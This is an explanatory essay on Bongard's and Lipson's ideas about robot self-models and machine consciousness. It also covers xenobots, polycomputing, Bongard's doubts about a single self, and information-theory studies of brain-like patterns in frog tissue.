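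Bongard said that the three of them had raised many questions and offered few answers, and that the best description of research he had found was "coming up with good questions". Elsewhere in the conversation, he was hopeful about chatbots as partners that could point out gaps in a person's thinking, but this doesn't imply that he thinks they are conscious.

### From self-simulation to feeling

Lipson's case for conscious machines depends on the idea that self-simulation differs only in degree between his robot arms, which simulate their bodies a moment ahead, and people, who imagine their lives years ahead. He told Quanta Magazine that his laboratory was also working on machines that model their own thinking, and that he expected this work to converge with the modeling of bodies. But he called it "completely a leap of faith" to believe that this would eventually lead to human-level cognition.

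A further argument is needed to get from cognition to feeling. A data center could run a detailed simulation of its own cooling system and use it to prevent overheating next week. It would score well on Lipson's scale because its time horizon is longer than that of any of his robots, but few people would conclude that it feels anything. The criterion may also leave out creatures that do feel, since an animal could be in pain without being able to imagine itself tomorrow.

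Lipson has suggested that human self-awareness may have evolved from the ability to simulate oneself, because that ability helps an animal adapt. This plausibly explains why evolution would favor accurate self-models, but not why having one should feel like anything, since the robots get the same practical benefit from numbers in a network.

Functionalists, who hold that consciousness depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of, have a serious reply. They can point out that nobody has identified what a machine would lack if it did everything a conscious brain does, so critics have little basis for insisting that something is missing. Whang places Lipson in this tradition, along with the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who expects consciousness to seem less mysterious as scientists learn more about the brain.

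This reply supports the possibility of conscious machines much better than it supports Lipson's criterion. A functionalist only has to hold that some set of functions is enough for consciousness. That set might include memory, attention, emotion or language as well as self-simulation, and Lipson's robots do very little of what a brain does. A functionalist can therefore consistently think that a robot arm with an excellent self-model feels nothing.

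According to White (2016), the philosopher Piotr Boltuc holds that robots are already "functionally" conscious, because they process information in ways that make correct results more likely. Boltuc also thinks that an AI could in principle perform every function people attribute to phenomenal consciousness by purely functional means. He argues that machines still lack a "generator of consciousness", which nobody yet understands. If he is right, no test of what a robot can do would show whether it feels anything. The weakness of his position is that "generator" is so far only a label for whatever machines lack.

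Bongard's emphasis on the body could be a proposal about that missing ingredient, but it isn't specific enough to settle the question. If the body matters because it gives a machine constant feedback from the world, a functionalist can add feedback to the list of required functions, and Lipson could meet that requirement by building robots that push on the world, and are pushed by it, more often. If the body matters because of what it is made of, functionalism is wrong, and better self-models would not help. Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2025) opens by claiming that the experts do not know which systems are conscious, and the choice between these two views of the body is a good example of why.

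## Bongard's doubts about a single self, 2021 to 2026

Much of Bongard's recent work uses living tissue instead of motors and plastic. With the biologist Michael Levin of Tufts University and others, he builds *xenobots*, living machines about a millimeter across made of frog cells. According to *Biological Robots*, the team also calls them "reconfigurable organisms" because researchers can detach and rearrange the cells like the modules of some robots.

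*Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines* (Bongard and Levin, 2021) describes how an early version came from a computer search. An evolutionary algorithm assembled simulated clusters of frog skin and heart muscle cells and looked for the ones that moved fastest. The team then built the winning designs by microsurgery, using cells from frog embryos. They did not alter the DNA or give the clusters a nervous system, so the clusters' unusual way of moving came from their shape and the arrangement of their tissue.

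A later kind of xenobot doesn't need heart muscle. According to *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* (2023), also by Bongard and Levin, frog skin cells on their own gather into a ball that moves around and can assemble loose cells into new xenobots. In a frog, neighboring cells would have kept these skin cells in a flat sheet.

The designers of the 2006 robot knew which parts belonged to it. It is less obvious what a xenobot's self-model would represent, because each cell is alive, maintains its own chemical balance and could have been part of a frog. Asking whether a xenobot has a model of itself means first deciding whether "itself" refers to a cell, a patch of tissue or the whole xenobot.

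### Machines and living things

In the 2021 paper, Bongard and Levin argued that most of the usual contrasts between machines and organisms describe old machines. For example, machines aren't always predictable, since programs that evolve or train robots often satisfy a request in a way nobody expected. Nor do humans design every machine, since an evolutionary algorithm designed the early xenobots. Bongard and Levin saw machines and organisms on a continuum that doesn't divide neatly by material or by whether something evolved. Bongard's reported view of consciousness as partly bodily was therefore probably not a claim about living tissue.

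Bongard and Levin did accept one difference between organisms and machines for the time being, which is that an organism's parts pursue their own goals at many scales. For example, a swarm of tadpoles swims in a circle that keeps food flowing past their gills. Each tadpole also competes with the others, while the organs of its face rearrange to form a frog's face. Engineers rarely build machines this way, but Bongard and Levin expected that to change.

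Bongard and Levin's main point about consciousness was that neither it nor self-awareness has a firm definition, so using either to separate life from machines is "an ill-defined exercise". They also noted that researchers can connect living brain tissue to machine-learning programs so closely that the two form one system. They concluded from such hybrids that there is no principled way to draw a crisp line between systems with true subjectivity and merely engineered ones.

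The argument from hybrids is the weaker of the two, because a blurry border can still have clear cases on either side, just as dusk has day and night. Bongard and Levin even wrote that the living tissue in such a hybrid houses the true "understanding", which is close to what a defender of living tissue would say.

Bongard and Levin mentioned the 2006 robot in the paper only as a case that blurs the distinction between robots with bodies and AI programs without them. Bongard had told The Engineer that the same robot could build up a sense of self. In the paper, he and Levin wrote about improved understanding of a robot's internal and external states, but did not claim that self-modeling gives a machine a self.

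*A Matter of Time* (2026) accepts that xenobots upset the old division between organism and machine, but proposes another test, based on how far a system produces and maintains its own link between sensing and acting. A xenobot could perform a task well and still score low if people had imposed that link. The 2006 robot would also score low, since its designers chose its sensors, motors and goal.

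### One particle, two computations

Bongard's doubts about the self owe a lot to work with a vibrating material. His doctoral student Atoosa Parsa had been looking for ways to compute with physical materials and found that a single particle could give two results at once. This led to the idea of *polycomputing*, in which one physical system carries out several computations at the same place and time, each visible to a different observer. Bongard explained the idea's origin in a recorded discussion with Levin and the cognitive scientist Tom Froese, *Conversation between Josh Bongard, Tom Froese, and I on Irruption Theory*, on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast.

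A particle in a vibrating material usually moves in a complicated way. A calculation called a Fourier transform splits that motion into separate frequencies. In Parsa's material, the strength of a particle's vibration at one frequency gave the result of an AND, which is on only if both inputs are on. The strength of the same particle's vibration at another frequency gave the result of an OR, which is on if at least one input is on.

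| Inputs | Reading at the first frequency (AND) | Reading at the second frequency (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| Both off | Off | Off |
| One on, one off | Off | On |
| Both on | On | On |

When only one input is on, two observers tuned to different frequencies get opposite answers, and neither is wrong. Bongard said the implications were "growing by the day" for him, and that the result had led him and Levin to rethink what it means to compute and possibly what it means to be alive.

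*There's Plenty of Room Right Here* applies the idea to biology. Levin told Froese that the levels and subsystems of a body all observe one another, and each uses the signals it gets as best it can. Evolution could therefore improve an animal by making one part better at interpreting another's signals, without changing the other part and disrupting everything else that depends on it.

Xenobots are one of the paper's examples, because the same genome and the same cells can produce either frog skin or a free-moving ball. This is a looser case than Parsa's particle, which produces both of its results at the same moment, since what the cells become depends on their setting.

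Even in Parsa's material, the observer only chooses which frequency to read, and anyone who reads that frequency will get the same answer. What the particle "is computing" depends on the observer roughly as the view of a house depends on where one stands.

Parsa described a stranger experiment in Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Conversation between Josh Bongard, Atoosa Parsa, Richard Watson, and I*. An observer briefly shakes one particle, stops, and then reads the output. A computation that was missing from the frequencies Parsa had checked now appears. Levin asked whether it had been there all along. Bongard pointed out that a Fourier transform covers only the frequencies someone chooses to examine, so the most anyone could say was "I didn't see it".

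Parsa granted that this was possible, but had also explained that the result came from the new wave mixing with the others in the material. If so, the observer had both read the material and changed it. Watson, a computer scientist, remarked that this amounted to programming it.

### From a self to selves

Neither recording has a date. The notes to the Froese conversation link to a 2024 paper of his, and Levin talks about his research on sorting algorithms as recent in both, so the conversations probably took place fairly close together. The quotations come from automatic transcripts, which may contain errors.

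Bongard opened the conversation with Watson by asking about choice. If physical constraints lock an agent's parts together and suddenly leave it with fewer options, he asked, might it say afterwards that it had made a decision? He asked the others to call this "agency" because he feared that the words "free will" would take up the rest of the hour.

Later, Watson said that the whole idea of being a self was nonsense. Bongard replied that it was "increasingly untenable to hold up". He and Levin had used the words "increasingly untenable" in 2021 about the distinctions between machines and living things.

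Bongard used Watson as an example. If Levin asked Watson a question at two in the morning, while Watson was sleepwalking and talking, the answer might contradict what Watson says when awake. Bongard called the night-time answer "just as valid". He said that the word "self" always implies a unity, and that "the best we can do is selves".

The example shows that one person can behave very differently at different times, but most people who believe in a single self already accept that. They would say the sleepwalker and the waking Watson are one person because they share a body and most of their memories. Bongard himself said that Levin would still be talking to Richard. His view is more persuasive as advice not to assume a single self than as proof that there isn't one.

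Levin was less radical. He thought selves exist, but that the word "self" refers to a temporary agreement between observers about how they will measure each other. Watson suggested something is a self to an observer if it responds to changes in how the observer approaches it, which a chair does not. He allowed that another chair might know how to get a response from it, and Bongard joked that the failing was Watson's.

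Bongard also wondered whether selves are special at all, or just things whose parts stay aligned for longer than most. He then proposed a "Goldilocks zone" in which the parts are neither too integrated nor too divergent and independent. For example, sand blowing across a beach is too loose to act as one thing, and the parts of a brick are too tightly bound to do anything separately. A xenobot, whose cells are individually alive but move together, falls in between. The zone is only a suggestion so far, because Bongard didn't say how to measure integration or where the zone begins and ends.

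### What happens to the self-model

Bongard did not apply any of this to self-models in either conversation. The consequences below are an inference from what he said.

In 2006, the robot's 15 candidate models contradicted each other, because a leg can't be both 10 and 20 centimeters long. But if what a system is doing depends partly on who observes it, some different descriptions of it can all be accurate. For example, a robot's self-model might treat the vibration of a leg as noise and still predict each stride well, while a technician listening to the same vibration can tell that a bearing is wearing out. The self-model is one of several accurate descriptions of the leg, and the one useful for walking.

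A robot's self-model can still be wrong, however. If the model makes a leg ten centimeters too long, the robot will stumble no matter who is watching. Levin told Froese that an observer's view is right to the extent that it makes the observer more effective, and wrong if it adds nothing. This standard fits the robot's case too, and the 2006 program similarly evaluated its models by their predictions.

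Levin also said that a much smarter outsider may understand a simple system better than the system does through its own self-model. Only Levin made this point, but the 2006 experiment illustrates it, since anyone in the room could have seen when the robot had settled on a wrong model of its body.

Lipson's measure of self-awareness depends on how well a machine simulates itself. If there are several valid views, someone must also decide which predictions count before the machine can have a single score. The robot with the worn bearing, for example, would score well on predicting its next stride and badly on predicting its next breakdown.

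The idea of plural selves goes further and raises the possibility of several self-models in one body. Levin's flatworms suggest what that might look like. According to Scientific American, he cut the heads off worms that had lived in rough-floored dishes. The tails grew new heads, and in a rough dish these worms learned to go for food sooner than worms from smooth dishes. Some of what they had learned had evidently survived outside the brain.

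The 2021 paper describes another of these experiments, on flatworms. Voltage patterns in cells other than neurons guide what a flatworm regrows after an injury. Researchers changed the pattern and produced worms that kept growing two heads even though their DNA was normal. The pattern is something like a self-model, except that it specifies the body the worm will build instead of predicting what its present body will do. A worm might carry one record of its body in its tissues and a different one in its brain, and it isn't obvious that either would be the worm's "real" view of itself.

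### Does the observer do all the work?

Froese liked the idea that one system can have many uses but worried that Bongard and Levin had given the observer too large a role. He asked whether polycomputing happens in the system or only in the observer's perspective.

An old argument in the philosophy of cognitive science lies behind the question. If a large enough collection of particles is bouncing around at random, an observer can read any computation into their motion by choosing which particles to track and how to interpret them. The computation then comes from the interpretation, and it would be odd to say that the particles themselves were computing anything. If the same is true of brains and robots, it is hard to explain how their states could be about anything, or why they would care about anything.

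Parsa's material can be defended well against this objection. Its observer picks one particle and one frequency, and the same rule then gives the right answer for every combination of inputs. With the random particles, the observer has to keep adjusting the interpretation to fit what the particles do. The objection is stronger against the broad claim that every part of a body computes different things for different observers, because nobody has written down the rule for reading most of those parts.

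Bongard did not use this defense and agreed with Froese that the observer is "a good scapegoat" and often an easy way to avoid hard questions about mind and matter. He replied by questioning whether the observer and the observed are separate. People think of observing as seeing, he said, and seeing suggests a distance between the two. He later described the observer as "within the observations themselves".

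A robot with a self-model is a good example of what he meant, though he didn't mention one. The 2006 robot was both observer and observed, and it had to move its body to learn about it. But this does not fully answer Froese, because one can still ask whether a system's interpretation of itself matches something that was already going on inside it. Levin answered that what an observer sees and can use is "as real as it gets", and that a system can be its own observer. He presented this as his own idealist position and wasn't sure that Bongard would agree.

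The difficulty is greater for phenomenal consciousness. It is reasonable to say that a particle computes AND for one observer and OR for another, but much stranger to say that an animal is in pain for one observer and not for another. If what an animal feels doesn't depend on who is observing it, then we can use polycomputing to show that its body does many things at once, but not to determine which of them it feels.

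### Letting AI try first

Froese's *irruption theory* assumes that caring about something makes a physical difference to an organism. A purely biochemical description leaves out the caring, so Froese expects that difference to show up as noise, meaning behavior the description can't predict. He suggested keeping an open mind about whether the physics that works in particle colliders is enough to explain living things.

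Bongard disagreed, "with respect". He said that people are poor observers and predictors, and that they are no longer the only ones who can try. He wanted to "let AI have a go at things" before anyone turned to non-physical explanations.

He supported this with a story from his years with Lipson at Cornell. They were developing a program that turned raw data into equations, and some geneticists tried it on data about how genes regulate each other. It kept producing equations the geneticists recognized, but with extra terms they couldn't explain. Lipson repeatedly sent Bongard back to find the bug. Eventually the geneticists decided that the extra terms made sense, and according to Bongard, the terms helped predict things that people had been unable to predict.

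The story is a good reason to be patient with unexplained noise, but one success can't show that all noise has a physical explanation. An AI's failure to predict an animal's behavior from its molecules would be just as hard to interpret, because the cause might be missing measurements or tiny differences that grow too quickly to track.

Froese answered that if the levels of a body are partly independent, as Bongard's own polycomputing paper holds, then there should be limits in principle to predicting the whole animal from its molecules. Levin guessed that any AI that succeeded would do so by finding large-scale patterns. Bongard wanted to treat that as a hypothesis to test, since an AI might be able to predict long-term behavior directly from small physical details.

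### Brain-like patterns in frog skin

Bongard has also helped look for signs of integration in xenobots. In *Identification of brain-like complex information architectures in embryonic tissue of Xenopus laevis* (2025), Varley, Pai and colleagues, including Bongard and Levin, studied xenobots that have no neurons. They used statistics from multivariate information theory, many of them developed for studying brains, where the values change with a person's cognitive, clinical or behavioral state.

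Information theory measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If two patches of cells tend to be active together, observing one helps predict the other. Multivariate methods can also find patterns that don't appear in any pair. For example, two patches might switch on and off at random, while a third is on only when exactly one of the first two is on. Knowing the state of one patch doesn't help predict either of the others, but knowing any two is enough to work out the third.

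Varley and his colleagues found the same patterns of coordinated activity in the xenobots as in brains. They offered three possible explanations but did not choose among them. The patterns may have arisen independently in the two kinds of tissue, they may be a byproduct of other processes that many forms of life share, or they may directly help living things, including xenobots, to adapt.

They did claim "unambiguous support" for the view that xenobots are integrated, complex systems in their own right. This claim concerns coordination, though the word "brain-like" in the title could easily suggest more. A statistic that tracks a person's mental state when measured in the brain does not necessarily track any mental state in skin. The study also does not independently confirm *Revealing non-trivial information structures in aneural biological tissues via functional connectivity* (Blackiston,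 Dromiack and colleagues, 2025), because four people, including Bongard, worked on both.

Measurements like these could eventually quantify Bongard's Goldilocks zone. They would not show that a xenobot has a self-model, because they measure coordination rather than prediction.

Another approach is to add neurons and see what changes. *Engineered Living Systems With Self-Organizing Neural Networks* (2026) describes "neurobots", machines built from frog cells that tended to move in more complex ways than versions without neurons. But the neurobots with more neural tissue also had a lower density of the cells whose beating hairs drive movement, which might account for some of the difference. The researchers could see that the neurons were active, but they couldn't tell whether the neurons steered the neurobots at all, because the neurobots rotated too much for the researchers to match neural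 activity to movement.
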